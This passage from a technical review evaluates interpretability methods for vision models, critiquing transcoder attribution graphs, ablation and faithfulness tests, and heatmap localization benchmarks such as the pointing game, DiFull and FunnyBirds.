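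The results also depend on the model and the transcoder. The score of CLIP ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, fell only from 84.34% to 80.94% with the same kind of transcoder, and to 83.12% with one that uses learned thresholds. A third kind, which also allows negative features, reduced it to 70.78%. When transcoders replaced everything in ViT-B/32, ordinary per-layer ones did slightly better than cross-layer ones, scoring 70.10% on ImageNet-100. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better in language models.

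Ding and colleagues report a better match for their icons. When they replaced all 12 MLPs of a CLIP model with per-layer transcoders, the top answer stayed the same for 90.2% of images, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the task was different, and each token could use 1,024 features instead of 128, which makes the MLP outputs much easier to reproduce.

### Removing a layer's contribution

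A cross-layer transcoder rebuilds the output of the last MLP as a sum of contributions from all 12 layers, and Chatzoudis and colleagues give each layer a score for its share. To test the scores, they ranked the layers separately for every image. They then removed the top layer's contribution, or kept only the top four, and used the altered sum in place of the last MLP's output. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/32, in percent:

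| Dataset | All contributions | Top layer removed | Only top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 | 59.68 | 59.96 |
| COCO | 43.26 | 42.98 | 43.02 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 | 74.94 | 80.56 |

The researchers conclude that the scores are faithful because removing the top layer hurts accuracy and keeping four layers mostly preserves it. The ImageNet-100 results fit that conclusion well. But on CIFAR-100, removing the top layer lowered accuracy by 1.63 percentage points, and removing the eight lowest-ranked layers lowered it by 1.35. The scores could still be accurate, since eight small contributions can add up to a large one, but the CIFAR-100 result doesn't support the claim that a few layers account for nearly all of the final representation.

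Part of the problem may be how the researchers ranked the layers. The figures above use scores averaged over all tokens, although only the class token's output can affect the answer at this point. When they ranked the layers by the class token alone, removing the top layer on CIFAR-100 caused a drop of 1.40 points and keeping the top four caused a drop of 0.59, which is closer to the expected pattern.

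On COCO, accuracy barely changed in either condition, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved, was 0.162 when the top layer was removed and 0.016 when only the top four were kept. On CIFAR-100, the two values were almost equal, at 0.080 and 0.071.

The experiment has no comparison with randomly chosen layers, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the ranking and how much from removing one layer instead of eight. It also covers only the last MLP. Because it removes all of a layer's features together, it can't show whether any single feature has the role a graph would give it.

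### Faithfulness, completeness and causality

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests circuits made of individual features. It uses three measures, all of which involve setting features to their median values across the dataset. The first two are based on $m$, the logit of the target class minus the average logit. If $G$ is the full graph, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit, with every feature at its median, then

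$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Faithfulness is $f(C)$, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit keeps its real activations. Completeness is $f(G \setminus C)$, the share that remains when only the circuit is removed. Lower completeness values are better, so the study reports one minus completeness.

Suppose $m$ is 10 for the full model and 2 for the empty circuit. If the "apple" circuit alone gives 9, its faithfulness is $(9-2)/(10-2) = 0.875$. If removing the circuit reduces $m$ to 3, completeness is 0.125 and the reported value is also 0.875.

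The causality score tests the links inside the circuit. The researchers remove the circuit's features in one layer and measure how much those in later layers weaken. If removing "green" and "round" lowers the activation of "apple" from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. The score averages these losses over layers and features.

The table gives the results for 1,500 ImageNet images, in percent. Higher is better in every row.

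| Measure | Circuit | Supervised vision transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| | Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| One minus completeness | Selected features | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| | Random features | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |
| Causality | Selected features | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| | Random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

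The faithfulness results are the most convincing. The selected features preserved far more of the model's behaviour than random ones in all three models.

Completeness is much less informative, because random circuits already score between 78% and 90%. Disturbing many features at once breaks the prediction whether or not they were important. DINOv2's score of 99.8% is less than ten points above chance. The study also limits every value to the range from 0 to 1, so if removing a circuit pushed $m$ below its value for the empty circuit, the negative completeness would count as a perfect 0.

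Random features are also a weak baseline, since a sparse autoencoder leaves most of its features inactive on any one token. The study includes stronger baselines. Circuits selected with uncorrected gradients, a more conventional method, had a faithfulness of 64.9%, 58.9% and 50.7% in the three models. Circuits made of neurons, selected with the full method, reached 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%. The features and the selection method both seem to have improved faithfulness.

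For each measure, the researchers varied the size of the circuit from no features to all of them and reported the area under the curve. The 94.1% is therefore an average over many sizes, and the small circuits that people look at, such as the Granny Smith circuit with three features per layer, could be much less faithful. Anyone relying on a particular diagram would need the score for that diagram.

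Removing selected features weakened later ones by just over half, compared with about a third for random circuits, which shows that the links partly reflect real causal effects. But strong links between features don't guarantee a good explanation of the output. The researchers also reimplemented an older method, cross-layer attribution, which selects features by their effects on later layers. Its causality scores of 54.8% to 57.2% equalled or slightly beat those of their own method, but its faithfulness was only 36.7% to 56.3%. Its circuits contained features that influence one another but missed much of what determined the class.

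### Noise and recovery in the icon circuits

Ding and colleagues disturbed features with random noise instead of removing them. For each icon, they ranked the paths in the circuit by strength and selected features from the strongest paths until these features accounted for a chosen share of the total MassFlow, the paper's measure of importance. They then added noise at four strengths to the selected features' outputs and measured how far CLIP's probability for the correct concept fell.

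With the second-strongest noise, disturbing features that held half of the MassFlow raised the negative log probability by more than 2, so the probability fell to less than a seventh of its original value ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). With the strongest noise, the increase ranged from 1.45 when the disturbed features held a tenth of the MassFlow to 3.40 when they held nine tenths. Disturbing the same number of random features from outside the circuit never raised the negative log probability by more than 0.0058.

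The difference is striking, but the control is weak because it matches the number of features and the strength of the noise, but not how active the features are or which layers they come from. About 95% of the transcoder features are inactive on any one icon, so most of the random ones were probably contributing nothing. A better control would use active features of similar strength in the same layers. The experiment also shows only that the selected features matter as a group, so a graph with the right features but the wrong edges could do equally well.

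The recovery experiment works in the opposite direction: the researchers kept the circuit intact, added the strongest noise to everything else, and then restored the other features, starting with the most active. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of features of the same size. Restoring 3% of the outside features brought the logit to 0.504 of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 0.985. Three controls used a random circuit, a random restoration order, or both, and stayed between 0.22 and 0.24 at the same point.

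Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a "necessary backbone" that needs only a small set of other features. The size of this set depends on what the 4% refers to. The 12 transcoders have 589,824 features in total, of which about 29,500 are active on an average icon. If the 4% is a share of all features outside the circuit, it is about 23,600 features, or roughly four fifths of the number that are active. If it is a share of only the active ones, it is nearly 1,200 features, still about seven times the 162 in the average circuit.

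The first reading would help explain why the logit has almost fully recovered at 4%, since only the weakest fifth or so of the active features would still be noisy. On either reading, the circuit is far from sufficient, as the researchers acknowledge.

Their evidence that the circuit is necessary comes from the random-circuit control, in which the logit did not recover even when they restored every outside feature. But the real circuit's features still carried the strongest noise in that condition, so the result is close to a repeat of the first experiment. Setting those features to zero or to their usual values would better test whether the model can work without them.

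### More active features than dimensions

The 1,024 active features also make interventions harder to interpret. An MLP output in these models has 768 dimensions, so any 768 linearly independent directions are enough to build it. The transcoder can use more features than that for every token.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose three features write in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the MLP output is $(3,2)$. Then

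$$(3,2) = 3\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) + 1\,(1,1) = 1\,(1,0) + 2\,(1,1)$$

All three descriptions reproduce the output exactly, but the first doesn't use the third feature and the last doesn't use the second. With 1,024 active features in 768 dimensions, there are at least 256 independent ways to shift the activations without changing the output. The encoder produces one description, but an accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the model itself divides the output that way.

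This makes the good replacement accuracy weaker evidence for the graph. The strongest features may still be meaningful, and the noise experiment shows that the model is sensitive to the directions in which they write. Repeating the analysis with fewer active features, such as the 48 or 128 used in other vision studies, would show whether the same circuits appear.

### Important steps in the error nodes

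An ablation test can succeed even if the graph misses an important part of the computation. When researchers remove a known feature, whatever the dictionary didn't capture usually stays in place. It may still contribute to the output, or it may be the real source of a later feature that the graph attributes to something else.

This may have happened in the Granny Smith circuit between layers 8 and 9, where colour and shape combine. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports in an appendix that the error node appears to play a significant role at this step and between layers 0 and 1. The combination of colour and shape may therefore be only part of what produces the Granny Smith feature.

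Ameisen and colleagues gave a language model a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features for refusal came from. Unusual images could cause the same difficulty in a vision model, and these are often the images that most need an explanation.

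The usual reply is that error nodes at least make the gap visible. Researchers can also measure it. In an example graph from a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input through features, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. The rest started at error nodes. It would help readers if researchers reported this share for every graph and also measured how much the logit changes when the error nodes are removed. Neither measurement is possible for the icon circuits, because they have no error nodes.

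### Attention that changes after an ablation

A graph with fixed attention can mispredict an ablation, as in the apple example, because removing a feature can change where later tokens attend.

In some cases, attention is the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a language model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for its answer, "B", mainly led back to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model appears to use this information to direct its attention.

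Researchers can measure the size of this error by removing features from the original model and letting attention change in response. Ameisen and colleagues did this for language models and compared the loss of activation in later features with the influence predicted from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a useful guide to which effects would be large.

They were a poorer guide to the exact changes. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly in later layers. The sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions, possibly because the replacement model also holds normalization fixed. Predictions about neighbouring layers are therefore more reliable than predictions about how an early feature affects the output.

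This objection applies less to the residual replacement model, because its edges use gradients through attention. When features are removed, its tests also measure the effects after later layers have responded, although its averaged features can't show which tokens' attention changed.

Ablation can also activate features that were absent from the graph. If a "tomato" feature was inactive only because "green" suppressed it, removing "green" could activate "tomato" and lower the "apple" logit further. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of suppression in language models, where features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". A graph normally contains only active features, so it doesn't show these effects.

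### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in a graph because one feature can write to many later layers. In the language model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, the original model may not use these shorter paths.

Their example is a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Some of these activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1, so this interaction disappeared. If the original model also relies on the interaction, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism even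 though the output is correct.

Removing the first feature while holding the MLP outputs in the intermediate layers at their original values would test for this error. If the cross-layer graph is right that the feature acts directly on layer 9, the effect on layer 9 should remain. If the effect disappears, the model was using intermediate steps that the graph leaves out. Removing the feature alone wouldn't reveal the error, because the output would fall whether the feature acts directly or through intermediate steps.

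### Circuits that vary between runs

Two circuits for the same behaviour can both pass an ablation test and still differ. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Seeing Through Circuits* using Vi-CD. The nodes in its circuits are whole attention heads and MLPs, not learned features. Vi-CD starts with all the connections between these nodes and tests each connection in turn by replacing its signal with the one from a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object. If the target logit hardly changes, Vi-CD removes the connection.

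On a supervised vision transformer, the method kept fewer than 10% of the connections and still classified images of the target class almost perfectly. However, circuits found for the same class from different samples of images had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each, a similarity of 0.6 means that they share 75.

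Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the model. Suppose either of two connections can carry the information that an animal has stripes. Removing the first has little effect because the second still carries the information, so the method discards the first. The second is then essential, so the method keeps it. A slightly different sample or testing order could lead the method to keep the first and discard the second. Both circuits would be faithful, but a reader who saw only one would wrongly conclude that the missing connection was irrelevant.

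Some of the variation could also come from noise in the samples or from the threshold for discarding a connection. Repeated runs on the same images would help separate these causes. The researchers suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits. A graph could show how often each connection appears across runs, so readers would know which parts to rely on.

Vi-CD also shows why direct interventions are worth the extra computation. A faster method estimates the effect of each connection from a single gradient, but on the supervised transformer it did little better than removing connections at random. Averaging gradients over several steps helped, but the resulting circuits needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD's for similar accuracy. The gains from gradient correction in the residual replacement model also indicate that plain gradients do not reliably predict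 the effect of removing something from a vision transformer.

The choice of substitute images also limits what a circuit can contain. Vi-CD's altered images keep the original background, so a connection that carries only background information looks unimportant. If a model recognized zebras partly by grassland, the zebra circuit would not show this. Graphs made of sparse features also vary with the random starting values of their dictionaries.

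### A common test for heatmaps and graphs

Deletion scores for heatmaps and faithfulness scores for circuits are not comparable, because one involves removing patches and the other removing features. A fair comparison could use two tests on the same model, images and class logits.

The first test turns the graph into a ranking of patches. In a graph that keeps tokens separate and starts from the patch embeddings, the score of patch $p$ is its total contribution to the logit through all paths:

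$$R_p = A_{p \to \text{logit}} + \sum_t A_{p \to t}\, g_t$$

Here $A_{p \to t}$ is the edge from the patch to feature $t$, and $g_t$ is how much the logit rises per unit of that feature, including its effects through later features. In the apple example, $g$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for "green" and $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ for "round". Suppose patch 1 contributes 1.5 to "green" and 1 to "round", while patch 2 contributes 0.5 and 2. Their scores are

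$$R_1 = 1.5 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.4, \qquad R_2 = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.8 = 1.8$$

The scores add up to 3.2, the contribution of "apple" to the logit. Patch 2 ranks first, mainly because it supplies more of the evidence for "round".

Credit that starts at error nodes doesn't belong to any patch, so researchers should report it separately. Graphs that average features over the image need another step, such as using gradients to trace each selected feature back to the patches. Using the patches where a feature is most active would be simpler but less reliable, because these are often not the patches that cause it to activate.

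Researchers can average finer heatmaps within each patch. They then remove equal numbers of patches according to each ranking, using attention masking and at least one kind of fill, and compare the deletion curves. They should also include a random ranking and one that removes patches from the centre outwards, since photographs often show the main object in the middle.

Another useful control is input times gradient, calculated with attention and normalization frozen but without any learned features. If its ranking does as well as the graph's, the features may explain what the model responds to, but they don't help locate the evidence.

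The second test checks predictions about features. For each feature $i$, the graph gives a predicted drop in the logit, $P_i$. The researchers remove the feature from the original model, let attention adjust and record the measured drop, $M_i$. The overall error is

$$E = \frac{\sum_i |P_i - M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i|}$$

If the predicted drops for "round" and "green" are 2.4 and 0.8, and the measured drops are 2.8 and 0.8, the error is $0.4 / 3.6 \approx 0.11$. Always predicting no change would give an error of 1, so a graph's error has to be well below 1 for the graph to be useful.

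The test should include active features that the graph leaves out, since the graph implies that removing them has little effect. It should also remove some features in groups, because removing only one of two redundant features can have little effect even when removing both has a large one.

The second test doesn't apply to attention rollout, which makes no predictions about features. It can be adapted for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network. Grad-CAM's weight for a channel, multiplied by the sum of the channel's values, predicts how much the logit will fall when that channel is set to zero. Comparing these predictions with those of a feature graph for the same layer would show whether learned features predict the model's behaviour better than the model's own channels do.

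## Do the explanations point to the right place in the image?

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a region that researchers marked in advance. They measure whether the heatmap matches human expectations if people drew that region around the object, or whether it finds the model's evidence if the experiment controls which parts of the image the model can use.

### Pointing at objects

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The test uses only the brightest point of the heatmap for a class present in the photograph. If that point is on an object of that class, or within 15 pixels of one, it counts as a hit; otherwise it is a miss. The score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

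Photographs often show the main object in the middle, so a rule that always points at the centre is a useful baseline. Zhang and colleagues also scored a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class is present. These are their results in percent for GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, on two photograph collections:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
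|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Saliency map (plain gradient) | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |

On this kind of network, Grad-CAM should have the same brightest point as class activation mapping, so it would have had no clear advantage over a saliency map. Later results favoured Grad-CAM more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, reports pointing game scores of 37.7% for saliency maps, 49.7% for integrated gradients and 54.2% for Grad-CAM, on images where always choosing the centre scores 27.8%. But integrated gradients had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.123 against 0.141. The thesis treats the pointing game as a measure of plausibility.

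Other tests use the whole heatmap. Chefer and colleagues marked every pixel with above-average importance and compared the result with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the heatmap marks 60 pixels, the object covers 50 and they share 40, the IoU is 40/70, or about 0.57. The table shows their 2020 results for a vision transformer on 4,276 ImageNet photographs, in percent:

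| Heatmap | Pixels classified correctly | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| Last layer's attention | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 79.70 | 61.95 |

Rollout beat Grad-CAM even though rollout gives the same map for every class. This is less surprising on ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object that a map of the model's attention will often cover. Chefer and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from the last layer's attention, so the result may not apply to versions of Grad-CAM that use the patch tokens.

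### A faithful map that fails

Suppose a model recognizes boats mainly by the water around them. For one photograph, the "boat" logit is 4, with 3 from the water and 1 from the boat. A faithful heatmap gives the water 75% of the importance. Its brightest point is on the water, which counts as a miss in the pointing game. The energy pointing game, which *DAVE* (2026) uses for vision transformers, measures the share of importance inside a box around the object, which is 0.25 here. A simple drawing of the boat's outline would count as a hit in the pointing game and score 1.0 in the energy pointing game, although it contains no information about the model.

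This may have happened in the original study. Zhang and colleagues list two typical failures, in which the heatmap for "sink" pointed at a faucet and the heatmap for "skis" pointed at ski poles. They attribute these failures to the objects often appearing together. If the network learned to use the faucet as evidence for a sink, the heatmap correctly showed what the network relied on, even though it was scored as an error.

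A shortcut inside the object causes the opposite problem. If a model recognizes freight cars by their graffiti, a heatmap that highlights the graffiti counts as a hit, and the score doesn't show that the model has learned the wrong thing.

### Image grids

One way to avoid relying on object outlines is to combine several photographs in a grid. The grid pointing game uses photographs of different classes that the model classifies with at least 99% confidence. For a heatmap of one class, the score is the share of positive importance in the correct cell:

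$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive importance of pixel $p$. A heatmap that spreads importance evenly scores 0.25 on a 2-by-2 grid and 0.11 on a 3-by-3 grid. The background of the correct photograph counts as correct, so a model that uses water to recognize boats no longer causes a problem.

But the model still processes the whole grid. If two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one cell can raise the logit for the breed in the other, and a faithful heatmap would lose points for showing it. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore added a stricter test called DiFull, which Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended to more networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. DiFull passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately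 and gives each cell its own classifier. The other cells then have no connection to the logit, so any importance the heatmap gives them is an error.

The two tests gave nearly opposite results on both VGG19 and ResNet-152, which are convolutional networks. In the ordinary grid test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and input times gradient were almost as likely to mark the wrong cells as the right one, while Grad-CAM did well. In DiFull, Grad-CAM did worse, and the three gradient methods were almost perfect because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero.

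Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, and Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages each channel's gradients over the image. If a channel for butterfly wings is equally active in both corners but only the top left cell affects the logit, Grad-CAM gives both butterflies the same value and scores 0.5, whereas HiResCAM would score 1.

Much of Grad-CAM's good result in the ordinary test also comes from the layer it explains. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and input times gradient to that same layer, the last convolutional one, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the pixel-level map from integrated gradients also raised its score, and on VGG19 a wide enough blur raised it above Grad-CAM's. This suggests that the pixel scores contained information about the right cell but that noise hid it.

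DiFull provides the clearest evidence about the model of any test so far, but it detects only large errors. A map that spread importance evenly over the correct cell would get a perfect score. DiFull also changes the network, and these experiments used only convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, researchers would have to block attention between the cells to get the same guarantee.

### Birds with known parts

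Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated cartoon birds, to find out which parts of an object a model uses. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and software can render any bird again without one of its parts. Half of the training images had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak resembles the training images, unlike a photograph with a grey square.

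The correctness score compares the importance of each part in the heatmap with the drop in the logit when that part disappears:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{\rho}}{2}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rank correlation over the test images. Random importance scores would give about 0.5, and a score of 0.75 means an average correlation of 0.5. This tests whether an explanation identifies the evidence the model uses, because the correct answer comes from the model's response.

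The contrastivity score tests whether the heatmap changes with the class. The researchers choose two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image. The heatmap for each species should favour the parts that belong to it. The table gives correctness followed by contrastivity:

| Heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.67 |
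| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.98 | 0.65, 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.48 |
| Attention rollout | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.76, none |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.74, 0.95 |

Rollout ranked the parts slightly better than the class-specific methods in the table, but it cannot produce separate maps for different species. Grad-CAM can in principle, but its contrastivity on the vision transformer was no better than chance. Small gaps in the table may not mean much, since the correctness of integrated gradients changed by 0.031 when Hesse and colleagues retrained the vision transformer.

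The highest correctness in the table, 0.76, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.52. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, which removes one part at a time and so underestimates the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the parts are independent, which may not be true in a real model.

### Rollout and Grad-CAM in newer tests

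Recent comparisons on vision transformers mostly favour Grad-CAM for localization. *HiLRP* (2026) ran the pointing game on ten architectures, including two standard vision transformers. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and 0.90 on these two, and rollout scored 0.64 and 0.48.

Grad-CAM's results imply that rollout scored below chance on one of the standard transformers. Grad-CAM's lowest score on any of the ten architectures was 0.55, and on one of them, EfficientViT, it did worse than a randomly chosen point. A random point must therefore have scored more than 0.55, which is higher than rollout's score on that transformer. A random score that high also means the objects were large enough to make the test fairly easy.

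Nishankar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from eight models. They recommend Grad-CAM as the default for localization on most vision transformers because it needs little compute, and rollout only when stability matters more than spatial precision. The methods ranked differently on convolutional networks and transformers, so results for one type don't reliably carry over to the other.

Scoring rules can also favour coarse maps. Quantus, a widely used software package, counts a hit if any of the brightest pixels lies on the object. In a map with one value per patch, at least 256 pixels share the highest value, and only one of them has to lie on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) converted every map to the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells, and the scores of the leading methods moved closer together. Two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation then led on a vision transformer,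 and Grad-CAM was among the leaders on ResNet-50.

A better-placed heatmap may still be less faithful to the model. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a model that combines convolutional layers with a transformer to outline foot ulcers in photographs. Grad-CAM matched the wounds better on two measures, but rollout did better in a combined deletion and insertion test on 200 images, scoring −0.069 against Grad-CAM's −0.116. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the two methods explained different parts of the model.

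### Heatmaps built from named concepts

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (ICML, 2026) developed *ConEx* to show both where the evidence is in an image and what it is. For each class, a language model suggests visible attributes, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute as a concept only if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and its overlap with the object passes a threshold.

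To find out how the classifier represents a concept, ConEx passes 100 image segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts through the network. Subtracting the second group's average activations from the first group's gives one weight $v_{k,h}$ for concept $k$ in each channel $h$. The method then computes

$$M_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h v_{k,h} A_h\Big), \qquad C_k = M_k \cdot \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{k,h})\, S_h, \qquad \text{Map} = \sum_k w_k C_k$$

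where $A_h$ is the channel's activation map. $M_k$ shows where the network detects the concept, after ConEx rescales it to between 0 and 1. $S_h$ is the channel's relevance to the class, from layer-wise relevance propagation, so $C_k$ is bright only where the concept is both present and relevant. The weight $w_k$ is the relative drop in the class probability when ConEx blanks out the concept's region. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is 0.75.

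The table shows results for ResNet-50. IIA, a newer method related to integrated gradients, was the strongest competing method in the deletion and insertion tests.

| Method | Insertion on ImageNet, % (higher is better) | Deletion on ImageNet, % (lower is better) | Mean IoU with object masks | FunnyBirds correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
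| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

ConEx came first in every column, but its design gives it some advantage. It sets its weights by measuring the effect of blanking out regions, which the deletion test also does. It selects concepts that overlap the object, which helps it on the test of overlap with the object. In the FunnyBirds test, Elisha and colleagues gave it the five true bird parts as its concepts.

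The selection step also limits what ConEx can reveal. For the model that recognizes boats by water, "water" would probably fail the overlap threshold because it lies outside the boat. The final map could then show only the boat's parts, even if they had little effect on the model's prediction.

The full method works only on convolutional networks. For vision transformers, Elisha and colleagues can estimate how important a concept is to a class overall, but they leave locating it in a particular image to future research, because attention mixes information between patches.

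### The patches that activate a feature

The same mixing affects sparse autoencoder features, so the patches where a feature is most active may not be the patches that caused it to activate. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 at a patch of bare floor, with 0.5 coming from the floor itself and 3.5 coming through attention from a pile of pills. A map of the feature's activation highlights the floor, while a causal map highlights the pills.

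CaFE, which Han and colleagues introduced in September 2025, produces the second kind of map. It explains the feature's activation instead of a class logit. An existing heatmap method, usually AttnLRP, traces that activation back through the autoencoder's encoder and the vision transformer to the image patches. Han and colleagues applied CaFE to features from every layer of a large CLIP model.

One feature looked like a detector for open mouths, but its causal map showed that it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Another feature, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background. Its causal map highlighted spilled pills, and the feature responded only when the pills appeared with a frowning face.

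Han and colleagues tested the maps by starting with a blank image and inserting patches in order of importance. In all the layers they compared, patches that CaFE ranked highly restored the feature's activation faster than patches chosen by activation. The advantage was modest for features whose active patches already matched their meaning. AttnLRP also worked better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and a method based on SHAP.

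The test has the same weakness as insertion tests for whole models, but it compares both rankings under the same conditions. It is good evidence that activation alone doesn't reliably identify the cause.

The problem was most common in late layers. The researchers checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand for features whose most active patches did not match their causal maps. These were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Most features would therefore get a reasonable label from their most active patches, but late features affect the output more directly, so mislabeling them could make an attribution graph misleading.

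### Changing one attribute at a time

A causal map can identify the patches that activate a feature without showing which property of those patches matters. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In synCUB, an image generator edits one attribute of a bird in a photograph, such as changing its breast pattern from solid to spotted, while keeping its pose and background. In synCOCO, the generator removes one type of object from a larger scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

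They first match features to human labels on ordinary photographs. An attribute can have up to three features, because an autoencoder sometimes splits one concept between several. The concept counts as present if any of its features is active. The test then measures how the features respond to the edits:

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the change for the one it removes. Suppose that in ten pairs, "spotted" switches on six times and "solid" switches off five times, with no changes in the wrong direction. The score is $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$, out of a maximum of 2.

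For CLIP, this score fell to nearly zero when the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one. A more common measure, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another, hardly changed. That measure supported the earlier finding that CLIP features are much easier to interpret than neurons, so the finding now looks less secure. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged the measure over all the features in an autoencoder, which is not its intended use.

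For top-k autoencoders on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the human labels better up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the extra features probably matched a label by coincidence or responded to something that usually accompanies the attribute. The largest dictionary in the study had 4,096 features, far fewer than each of Ding and colleagues' transcoders, so the results may not apply to attribution graphs.

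These autoencoders also work on a single vector for the whole image, so the test can show that a feature responds to a spotted breast, but not that the model located the spots correctly.

### A localization score for attribution graphs

The vision graphs described so far have no localization scores, and those that average features over the image contain no positions to test. CaFE offers a way to add them. Researchers could make a causal heatmap for each node and combine the heatmaps according to how much each node contributes to the logit:

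$$R_p = \sum_i c_i\, H_i(p), \qquad \sum_p H_i(p) = 1$$

Here $c_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the logit, including its effects through later features, and $H_i(p)$ is the share of the feature's activation that comes from patch $p$.

In the Granny Smith example, "green" contributes 0.8 to the logit and "round" contributes 2.4. Suppose half of the evidence for "green" comes from the apple and half from a leaf, while "round" gets 90% from the apple and 10% from the leaf. Then

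$$R_{\text{apple}} = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 2.4 \times 0.9 = 2.56, \qquad R_{\text{leaf}} = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 2.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$$

and the apple receives 80% of the total. The sum leaves out the later "apple" feature, because including it would count the same evidence twice. The simplest way to prevent this is to use features from one layer of the residual stream. That does not work for transcoder features, since information can bypass any single MLP, so those graphs need the path-based patch scores described earlier.

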